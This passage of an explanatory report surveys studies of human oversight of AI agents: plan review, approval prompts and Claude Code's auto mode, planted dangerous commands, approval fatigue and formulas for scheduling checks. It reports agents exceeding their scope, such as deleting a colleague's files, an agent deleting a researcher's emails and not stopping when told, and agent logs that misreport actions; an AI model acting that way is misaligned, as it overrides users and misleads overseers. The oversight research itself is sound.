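The study tested all of Waypoint's features together, so it can't show which ones improved the ratings. The largest gap was in the ease of giving feedback on a specific part of the plan, rated 4.71 out of 5 compared with 2.86. Participants also felt better able to judge the plan's assumptions (3.81 compared with 3.13). However, they apparently never used the option to reject an assumption or decision, so any objections must have come through comments.

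Participants took 67 separate actions in Waypoint, of which 56 were comments, eight were changes to the criteria and only two were direct edits. Having few direct edits may be good, since people who edited sound plans in the experiment by He and colleagues often made them worse. With a comment, the user explains what is wrong and leaves the agent to fix the rest of the plan to match.

### Better oversight or more confidence?

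Waypoint's reviews seem to have had more effect on the finished work. The researchers counted as a commitment any participant's request that became part of the accepted plan and that they could look for in the code, the tests or the record of the run. Agents carried out 94% of commitments with Waypoint and 61% with ordinary plans.

But six of the seven failures with ordinary plans concerned tests, final checks or delivering the work in small stages. Waypoint gives the agent explicit instructions to check its work against the criteria as it goes, so the improvement may come from those instructions rather than better review. Excluding those six, one commitment failed with ordinary plans and two failed with Waypoint. In one of the Waypoint failures, the agent built the server's part of a restore function but left out the interface the participant had asked for. In the other, it used a method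 the plan had specifically excluded.

Every implementation passed the researchers' tests of the required features, including 16 that agents wrote with no plan. Either the tasks were easy enough for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do without a reviewed plan, or the tests missed the differences. The tests did miss some differences, since one agent with an ordinary plan passed them all after finishing only the server side and leaving out the planned web and mobile interfaces. Waypoint's agents added more tests of their own (an average of 7.6 compared with 3.3), but they took longer (21.7 minutes compared with 15.0) and cost more ($4.15 compared with $3.29).

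Participants had more trust and were more willing to let the agent proceed, but there is little sign that they understood the work better. Neither their scores on a short quiz nor their ratings of how well they understood the plan differed significantly between the two methods. When asked to choose, though, 15 of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding. The quiz could easily have missed a real improvement, because it had only two questions on the unfamiliar project and one on the participant's own plan.

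Participants had reason to trust the plans, which led to software that passed its tests. But the study can't show whether Waypoint helps people tell good plans from bad ones, because the researchers did not plant any faults. If a clearer format made people more willing to accept every plan, including faulty ones, trust would rise as it did here, but the detection rate would fall.

Waypoint seems to direct people's attention to more useful questions, but nobody yet knows whether this helps them catch more mistakes. An experiment could test this by hiding a false assumption or omitting a requirement in half of the plans and counting how many people stop those plans with each format. It should also count the sound plans that people reject, since a format full of warnings might make them suspicious of every plan. Until then, greater confidence in a plan does not justify removing later checks.

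Even less evidence supports forcing people to stop and think. The closest test, by Ghosh and colleagues, gave contradictory results. It had some participants find the assumptions themselves, whereas Waypoint has the agent list them. Waypoint's approach takes less effort from the reviewer, but it can't reveal assumptions that the agent fails to identify.

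## What happens when people must approve every action

People approve almost every prompt they see, and in the largest experiment so far they approved most of the dangerous ones too. So the traveller may still approve a bad payment, even if she has to review every action and could reject it.

### How products ask

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that 15 of 21 widely used agent products had some form of action prompt in April 2026. Only 5 of the 59 research papers it reviewed proposed one.

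The products differ in when they ask for approval. Some ask before every command. Codex lets the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage, and asks only when an action would reach outside it. Others ask when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns. This choice greatly affects the user's workload. A single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts in Claude Code, and Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut the number of prompts by 84%.

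Most products let the user allow or deny a single action, or allow that kind of action from then on. Each "always allow" gives the agent more freedom, and Wang and colleagues found only two products with any way to reduce that freedom later. A few tools let the user correct an action before approving it, so a traveller could fix a misspelt surname before a booking goes through.

Most approval prompts give the user little information for judging the action. Claude Code shows the exact lines that a file edit will change, but the usual prompt for other commands is their raw text. Some products ask for permission with no context at all.

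Wang and colleagues found no product that trusted a language model alone to judge whether an action was safe, but that is no longer true. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, where an automatic reviewer makes most of these decisions instead of the user.

### Reading a 97% approval rate

Claude Code users approve 97% of action prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through without reading, and it used this data to defend making auto mode the default. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

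They may well do so, but an approval rate can't establish it. Write *b* for the share of requests that a user should reject, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the share of acceptable requests that the user rejects anyway. The overall rejection rate is

*b* · *d* + (1 − *b*) · *f*

Suppose 30 of 1,000 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 30, and so approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but stops about one of the bad ones. If only one request in 1,000 is bad, the approval rate is even less informative, because nearly all the rejected requests are harmless whether or not the reviewer catches the bad one.

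The 39% figure for plans has the same weakness. Some users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, and people who ask for a plan have usually already decided to review it. In the experiment on six everyday tasks, people who could not edit the plans caught only 13% of the flawed ones. Still, the gap between 3% and 39% suggests that Claude Code users will say no when the question seems worth answering.

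To measure detection, researchers need to know which requests are bad. The easiest way is to plant one.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its prompts. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no harm, because only the prompt's text had changed. Anthropic also ran its automatic reviewer on the same commands.

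The testers stopped 143 of the commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. The automatic reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automatic reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

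In this study, keeping human approval alongside the automatic reviewer would have added almost nothing to detection. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the reviewer let through, which would raise the combined detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts. The automatic reviewer's rate did not change with session length.

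### How much the experiment can bear

Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts, and it had a commercial reason to want this result because it sells models designed to run for hours without interruption. The design therefore deserves close scrutiny, and it has several weaknesses.

The testers had little to lose, because they were not working on their own projects and a command that wipes a disk does no lasting damage in an environment built for a study. Some of them may therefore have understood the command and approved it anyway. A developer working on a real database would presumably be more careful. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful than usual.

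A more serious problem is that Anthropic does not say how many harmless commands the automatic reviewer would have blocked in these sessions, or how many the testers rejected. A reviewer that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 commands and been useless. Anthropic's earlier post reports that an older version of the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its own staff's ordinary work. So the 89% probably didn't come from blocking everything, but the two figures come from different versions of the reviewer and different work.

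Differences between testers could also explain the decline over a session. Anthropic doesn't report assigning the position of the dangerous command at random, so testers who had already answered 50 prompts when they saw it may have been the ones who answered quickly and read little from the start. Following the same testers over time, with several planted commands each, would distinguish the two explanations.

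Finally, the study used "clearly dangerous" commands, which are the easiest for software to catch and should be the easiest for people too. In Anthropic's earlier post, its automatic reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. Anthropic then called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand. The newer study is consistent with this, but it suggests that few people review every action that carefully.

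None of these objections is enough to explain such a low catch rate. Even if people caught four times as many on their own projects, they would catch only 54%. The 13.6% figure may not hold in other settings, but developers answering a stream of prompts will probably approve many commands they should stop.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that an 11% miss rate lets many dangerous commands through, and he would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He prefers to run agents without access to anything they could badly damage, which makes the outcome depend less on human or automated review.

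### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm meant damage on the level of deleting rows from a company's live database. Of the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

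This avoids the artificial setting of the experiment, but it is much weaker evidence about cause. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier. The analysis included only accounts that had agreed to share their data.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and 20 of them involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode might attract more flags because its sessions run longer, for example. Anthropic would need to publish the harm rate across all sessions to rule this out.

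### Two independent tests

People scored much better in the closest independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. The study took them about 11 minutes on average. The assistant took 18 actions involving email, a calendar and a trip to the airport. Eleven were necessary for what the user had asked, and the other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

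The 34 people who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of the excessive actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they were not rejecting actions at random. One action counted as excessive, a call to the airport to confirm the flight, was debatable, and 30 of the 34 people allowed it. Without that call, the share of excessive actions they stopped rises to 68%.

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap from 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, whereas Claude Code's typically show a command. Yan's participants had no work to do besides supervising the assistant. Seven of the 18 actions they saw were excessive, compared with one planted command in a whole session at Anthropic, and the excessive actions were mostly minor. The two studies cannot establish which difference mattered most.

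Yan also tested whether people decide better with fewer prompts. For a second group, a model automatically allowed eight harmless actions and sent people the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. This group stopped 53.9% of the excessive actions, slightly fewer than the group that saw all 18 prompts. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Most of these rules required the assistant to ask, so people still answered 10.9 prompts on average, and only 40% of the excessive actions were stopped. Yan assigned some of this group after the random assignment had ended. Eighteen prompts in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone, so the study is weak evidence about long sessions. But it suggests that cutting the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people better at answering the rest.

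Automatic reviewers, meanwhile, do much worse when the danger is less obvious. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested them on requests that left out who owned what. In one task, the user asked for old experiment files to be deleted without saying whose, and the agent tried to delete a colleague's. These are the results for three products:

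| Automatic reviewer | Out-of-bounds actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 54% | 37% |
| Codex | 93% | 10% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 31% |

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier test on the same tasks, in which Claude Code's reviewer approved 70.3% of the out-of-bounds actions it checked and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

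Most of these errors came from missing information. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Stating the rule cut the share of bad actions approved to between 8% and 26%. A user often knows such a rule without writing it down, which would give her an advantage over the software if she read the approval prompt. Nobody has yet given people and automatic reviewers the same ambiguous requests, so the 89% and 13.6% apply only to dangers that software detects well.

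### Why people approve dangerous actions

Testers' catch rate for dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5%, which fits the usual account of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention the more prompts they answer. But they missed about 83% of the dangerous commands that came early, before this experiment could have tired them. They may have brought a habit of approving without close attention from their daily work. Either way, giving people a rest would not prevent most of the misses.

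Studies of browser warnings show that habituation, the fading of a response to a repeated signal, isn't inevitable. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) covers more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's security certificate, they clicked through a third in Firefox and 70.2% in Chrome. One possible reason for this gap is that Firefox could save a user's decision about a site, so its users saw the same warning less often.

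Certificate warnings also tended to be false alarms, since many harmless sites had faulty certificates. People learn how often an alarm is real and respond accordingly. Hospital staff, who hear monitors sound all day for patients who are fine, call this alarm fatigue. Action prompts are similar. The people in Yan's study who approved every action spent about 8 seconds on each prompt. If only one in 1,000 prompts is dangerous, a developer working at that rate would spend more than two hours checking them to find it, so skimming is a sensible response.

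Rare problems are harder to catch, even for people who are trying. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening luggage for weapons. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who rarely find anything get used to answering "no" and stop searching sooner. Reading a command is a different task from searching an image, so the numbers won't transfer, but the same effect would help explain why people did so much better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's.

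In other cases, paying attention would not have helped. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling people's files. User review played a part in 105 of them, including 31 in which the approval prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so a person can't tell from the prompt whether it deletes something.

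Developers may also not think of approval prompts as the place to be careful. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among everyone else, which is not a significant difference. But a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so code review won't reveal it.

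Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users probably hear about more incidents and see more prompts. The data are self-reported, and the sample was recruited largely through LinkedIn and a paid survey site. Developers who inspected the agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to sensitive files without close review.

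### Turning the prompts off

Many people respond to constant prompts by getting rid of them. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. According to Anthropic, 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

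Users who are prompted before every harmless command may turn off the prompts, including those that would have come before harmful commands. Detection rates don't measure this effect. Of the 105 file mishaps in which user review played a part, 80 involved actions that the user had set the agent to approve automatically.

Software that learns from a user's answers can make this worse. If the traveller has approved 50 prompts in a row, a program might conclude that she is happy for the agent to do similar things without asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, warns against this inference because repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. The traveller's later approvals are probably weaker evidence of what she wants than her earlier ones.

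### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users may be replacing approval of each action with interruptions. In February 2026 Anthropic published *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study of how people use Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%, Blockchain News reported. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. According to a summary posted by CFA UK, Anthropic interprets this as people no longer reviewing each action and stepping in "only when needed".

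That is a plausible account of how a skilled supervisor works, but the data also fit less flattering explanations. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, whereas someone who has turned prompts off has to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise as people turned prompts off, even if they supervised no better than before. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the increase as small. The study, in the text reposted by The Greek Courier, notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to suit themselves. An interruption rate also has the same flaw as an approval rate, because without planted errors nobody can tell how often people interrupted when they needed to.

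When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in, the most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% said they intervened because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching seems to work best for problems that build up over several minutes, such as an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program, and people can usually still undo those.

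An irreversible action may leave no time to react. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting on her email. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. The traveller could interrupt a flight search when the agent opened the wrong month, but a payment goes through in about a second, which would leave her even less time than the researcher had. She therefore needs the agent to stop before it pays.

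## Calculating when a person should check

A stop before the payment gives the traveller a chance to save her fare, but it doesn't determine how many other stops the agent should make. Each stop takes some of her time, while skipping one lets mistakes build up for longer. Zhou and colleagues turned this trade-off into a formula for the schedule of checks with the shortest expected time. The formula works for steps that the agent can redo, so a payment needs a different rule.

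### The time it takes to fix a mistake

In their preliminary study, people handled the agent's mistakes in much the same way each time. They first checked whether the final result looked right. If it didn't, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that step on. They searched for the wrong step in 35 of 40 runs and told the agent how to correct it in 33. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one run, the agent's log listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

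The longer the gap between checks, the more steps there are to search through and redo. If the user has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c*ⱼ + *P* · *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*ₘ · (*D*ₘ + *x*ₘ + *R*ₘ + *V*(*m* − 1))

The sum covers each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. In slightly simplified notation, the symbols are:

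| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c*ⱼ | Time to confirm the result after step *j* |
| *P* | Chance that all the steps from *i* + 1 to *j* succeed, found by multiplying their separate chances |
| *F*ₘ | Chance that step *m* is the first to fail: the chance that the steps between *i* and *m* succeed, times the chance that *m* fails |
| *D*ₘ | Time to inspect the steps from *i* + 1 to *m*, one by one |
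| *x*ₘ | Time to tell the agent how to correct step *m* |
| *R*ₘ | Time for the agent to redo the steps from *m* to *j* |
| *V*(*j*) | Shortest expected time from step *j* to the end, which is the lowest *T*(*j*, *k*) over every possible next check *k*; after the final check it is 0 |

The user always spends time *c*ⱼ. If every step has succeeded, she carries on from *j*. If step *m* was the first to fail, she finds it, corrects it and waits for the agent to redo the steps. The redone steps can fail too, so she has confirmed results only up to step *m* − 1. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule. When choosing a schedule, Zhou and colleagues also leave out the correction time *x*ₘ, because the user has to correct each error no matter when she finds it.

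Each value depends on later ones, so the program works backwards from the end of the task, where there is always a check. It calculates the shortest time with one step left, then with two, and so on to the start. This gives the best place for the next check from every point in the task. If a failed check sends the user back to step three, the program has already calculated where she should check next, unless the agent has changed its plan.

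### A two-step example

Suppose a task has two steps, and confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Each step succeeds 90% of the time. When only step two is left to confirm, the user spends one unit on the check. One time in ten the step has failed, so she spends a unit inspecting it and another waiting for the redo, and is then back where she was:

*V*(1) = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 1 + *V*(1))

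This gives 1.33 units. Checking after each step means going through the same process twice, which takes 2.67 units.

With a single check at the end, step one is the first to fail 10% of the time. The user then inspects one step, waits for two and starts again. Step two is the first to fail 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). She then inspects two steps, waits for one and has only step two left to confirm. If *E* is the expected total,

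*E* = 1 + 0.1 × (1 + 2 + *E*) + 0.09 × (2 + 1 + 1.33)

which gives 1.88 units. A less reliable agent reverses the order:

| | Each step succeeds 90% of the time | Each step succeeds 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One check at the end | 1.88 | 8.5 |
| A check after each step | 2.67 | 8 |

The two schedules take equally long when each step succeeds about 62% of the time. These totals assume the user keeps the same schedule after a failure. The full formula lets her switch to the better one, which lowers the two losing totals to 2.59 and 8.25 but doesn't change which schedule wins.

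The same method can schedule checks for the first four steps of the trip, before the agent pays. If each step has a 90% chance of success and every time in the calculation is set to one unit, a single check just before payment gives a total of 3.56 units. Adding a check after step two, when the agent has chosen a flight, raises the total to 3.68. But if redoing a step takes two units, the extra check reduces the total from 4.64 to 4.39.

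For long tasks of similar steps, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a simpler rule for automatic checks, related to a classic formula for how often a long computation should save its progress. The best number of steps between checks is roughly √(c × n), where c is the work a check takes, measured in steps, and n is the average number of steps between errors. If a check takes as much work as one step, it should run about every three steps when errors come every 10 steps, and every ten when they come every 100. The rule applies only if part of the work is the same however many steps a check covers. If the work is purely proportional to the number of steps covered, it's best to check after every step.

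### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on simulated agents with fixed timings and planted errors. The 48 participants supervised agents filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and playing a cooking game (16 steps). They supervised each task once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end.

The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The saving was largest for shopping (17%) and smallest for image editing (7%). Extra checks saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but they added 4.5% when it came late. After an early error, a user who checks only at the end has to wait for the agent to redo most of the task, while checks made before a late error take time and find nothing.

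The average saving would probably be smaller in everyday use, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates used in Zhou and colleagues' model, the agent would complete about a third of runs without an error, and extra checks would only slow those runs down. People also spent 78% of the measured time waiting for the agent. A traveller who answers email while she waits would benefit less from a shorter redo, but each check would still interrupt her.

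The participants compared the schedule only with a check at the end, so the benefit may have come from having any checks along the way. Zhou and colleagues simulated schedules that placed checks at random, and the best of these took only slightly longer than the model's. When the steps are all similar, the number of checks seems to matter more than their position. Position matters more when some steps are riskier than others. In another simulation, where four steps in the middle of a task were unreliable, the model placed more of its checks there.

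Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. However, some expected fewer checks on tasks that looked simple, such as shopping, even though agents often failed at them. The study reports time and preferences but not how many errors participants missed, so it can't show whether the schedule helped them catch more mistakes.

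### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the agent can redo any wrong step, that reviewers recognise errors when they look, and that nothing is lost except time. The second assumption failed even in the preliminary study, where people missed an error in 5 of 40 runs. In two of these, the agent had picked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links, and it was unclear whether that was a mistake. In the other three, people could see that something had gone wrong but not where the error started.

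A missed error does extra damage in this model, because confirming a step marks all the earlier ones as correct. If the traveller approves the completed form without noticing the wrong date, the program has no basis for asking her to check the date again.

The schedule also requires an estimate of how often each step succeeds. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from benchmark results and updating them with use. If α counts successes and β counts failures, the estimate is α/(α + β), so a step with nine successes and one failure starts at 90%, and two more failures reduce it to 75%. But an error that nobody notices would count as a success and raise the estimate, so the program would schedule fewer checks for a person who misses errors and needs more help. Asking the agent how sure it is may not help either. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes models as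 systematically overconfident when asked, and the problem can get worse over many steps.

The remaining assumptions matter most for irreversible actions. In a 16-step simulation, the model placed a check after nearly every step when each step succeeded 70% of the time or less. At 99%, it placed only one check, after the last step. If that step is a payment, the check comes after the money has gone. So as agents improve, the formula moves towards a schedule that gives the traveller no chance to stop a bad payment. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest that future versions should count money and risk as well as time, and should consider mandatory checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is.

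### Before a step that can't be redone

When the agent can't redo a step, a check afterwards can't prevent the loss, so the question becomes whether to check before it. Let *q* be the chance that an earlier step contains an error, *d* the detection rate, *L* the loss if the error goes through and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *qL*. With one, the traveller pays *c* and still loses *q*(1 − *d*)*L* on average from errors she misses. She should check if

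*q* · *d* · *L* > *c*

This leaves out some smaller costs, such as fixing the errors she finds and delaying sound bookings that she stops by mistake. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for checking text that software has read from financial documents. A person should review an item if its chance of being correct is below

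1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

where *r* is the chance that it is still wrong after review. No single confidence level can therefore suit every item, because the loss, the cost of review and the reviewer's skill all vary. If *r* is high enough, review isn't worth paying for at all.

For the trip, suppose each of the four steps before payment succeeds 90% of the time. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. With $2,000 at stake, the expected loss is $688. Multiplying this by the detection rate gives the value of a check just before payment:

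| Success rate of each step | 17% detection | 5% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $117 | $34 |
| 99% | $13 | $4 |

This calculation is an illustration rather than an estimate, because its two detection rates may not apply to flight bookings. They come from Anthropic's testers, who faced dangerous commands early in a session or after 50 or more prompts. The calculation also assumes every error costs the whole fare, but a misspelt name might cost only a correction fee.

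Even so, the check seems worth making in all four cases. If the traveller values her time at $30 an hour, two minutes of checking cost her $1. The possible loss is so much larger that this conclusion holds even for a much more reliable agent and a fairly inattentive reviewer. At 90% success and 17% detection, making the same check earlier, after step two, would reduce the expected final loss by only $65, because it could catch only the errors made by then.

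The table also shows how routine prompts could weaken the final check. If each of the four steps takes a dozen actions, she would see 48 prompts before the payment if the agent asked at every action. If these lower her detection rate from 17% to 5%, the final check loses $83 of its value, or about $1.70 per prompt. Her time would cost only about 7 cents per prompt, based on the 8 seconds each took in Yan's study.

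People would have to catch about 13% of errors at the earlier prompts to make up for the weaker final check, and Anthropic's testers averaged 13.6%. So prompts at the actions where mistakes happen, such as selecting a date, might be worth the attention they take, but prompts before scrolling down a page would not be, because there is no mistake to catch. It's also uncertain how much of the testers' decline came from the prompts themselves.

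### Sharing out limited attention

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this loss of attention. The reviewer catches everything until the number of prompts exceeds a set capacity, after which reliability falls by two percentage points per prompt until it reaches 20%. Turan applied the simulation to 125 actions by coding agents, many of them chosen to be hard to judge. With a capacity of 25 prompts, sending every action to the reviewer let through 57% of the dangerous ones, while sending only 64% of the actions let through 42%.

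Turan says this result follows from the assumed decline, not from measurements of people. It shows that more review can make a system less safe, but not how much review it takes for this to happen with a real reviewer. Turan also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches everything, which is far more optimistic than the experiments support.

Small changes in this kind of assumption can have large effects. *READY or Not* (2026) calculates how many of a business agent's cases need human review to reach a required level of reliability. Lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent for review by 23 percentage points, to 76%. At the 80% rate, 311 of the 496 policies tested sent every case to a person. People caught well under 80% of the errors in most of the experiments on plans and prompts, so calculations that assume rates like these probably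 overestimate the reliability that human review provides.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when a reviewer can check only *k* cases, the way to minimize loss is to pick the *k* cases where review is expected to reduce it most, and to stop early if the expected reduction reaches zero. These are not always the riskiest cases, because the reduction depends on how well the reviewer would do as well as how likely the model is to be wrong. If the reviewer takes over the decision and is right less often than the model on those cases, review lowers accuracy.

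*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar formula for ranking answers. It multiplies the risk that an answer is wrong by how easily someone could fix it and how much it matters, then divides by the cost of review. The researchers tested the formula on 720 answers, half of them wrong, with a limit of 144 reviews. Almost all the answers selected were wrong, whether ranked by risk alone or by the full formula. But the available evidence could correct about 102 of the answers selected by the formula, compared with about 43 of those selected by risk alone.

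The test had no human reviewers, and the researchers decided in advance which types of error were easy to fix, so some of this gain came from the test's design. The principle still applies to the trip, where a booking that the agent has already paid for ranks low for review, however likely it is to be wrong, because the traveller may no longer be able to fix it.

Other models set an overall share of actions to review. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the average cost per action is

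*c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

where *a* is the share of actions that run without review, *c* is the cost of reviewing one, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed one and *β* measures how much errors spread. In the book's examples, if the harm is about a third of the review cost, people should review about a fifth of actions. If it is 80% of the review cost, they should review nearly all of them.

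This could help a company decide how many reviewers to hire, but it is a poor guide to the traveller's bookings because it treats all actions as equally harmful, and nearly all the danger in her trip is in the payment. It also assumes that review removes the harm completely. For a company, review also delays other work waiting for the same person. *Queue & AI* (2026) accounts for this with a risk threshold for review that depends on how busy the reviewers are.

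### Asking a question instead

Some errors happen because the agent doesn't know what the user wants, and it can avoid these by asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate whether a question is worth the interruption. Let *V*(*b*) be the expected value of the best action given the agent's current beliefs *b*, and let *b*ᵧ be its beliefs after hearing answer *y*. The question is worth

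Σ *P*(*y*) · *V*(*b*ᵧ) − *V*(*b*)

where the sum covers every possible answer. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the cost of asking, or acts if no question is worth its cost.

Suppose the booking agent is 80% sure that the traveller wants to fly on the 9th. Paying for the wrong day would waste $2,000, so acting without asking has an expected loss of $400, and a reliable answer would be worth that much. The agent may be only 50% sure that she prefers a window seat to an aisle seat, but if the wrong seat is a $10 inconvenience, asking is worth just $5. An agent that considered only its uncertainty would ask about the seat first.

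Dong and colleagues tested the method on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without needing a confidence threshold for each task. It did worse when the penalty for asking a question was high. In one set of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 at a moderate penalty, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At four times that penalty it scored −0.96, whereas asking nothing would have scored 0. The method also relies on the model's own probabilities, which were less accurate for medical diagnosis than for the guessing game.

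*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility of correcting the agent afterwards. Its method, REVOIR, compares the value of asking first with the value of acting now. If the user can correct the result, acting now also gives the agent information, because her correction shows what she wanted. If the action is final, the agent doesn't get this information. In a test with a small Llama model, REVOIR was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total when users could correct its answers. In simulated household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%.

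When the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini more time to think without REVOIR, it asked very few questions, and its answers didn't consistently improve.

This is the closest match to the difference between editing a form and paying for a ticket, although the worst results in these tests were a poor answer and an unwanted breakfast. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead. At step two of the trip, the date is still easy to correct, so the method could undervalue asking about it, even though the loss comes three steps later.

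Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tried a simple limit on the number of questions. They tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users. Each question cost between one and three units of attention, and cost more if it was hard to read or the agent could have found the answer itself. These were the results compared with unlimited questions:

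| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

The agents kept 86–94% of their total score, but that figure overstates how well they did because they could do much of the work without asking anything. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention their questions required by only 16%, and the researchers' version of a value-of-information rule did not reduce it at all. Some models gained far more from their questions than others, and neither the number of questions a model asked nor how well it did without asking predicted the gain. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-6 Astra gained 31.9 points from an average of 1.6 questions, while GPT-4.1 gained 5.5 points from an average of 5.7. Limits on asking should therefore probably be looser for models whose questions help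 more.

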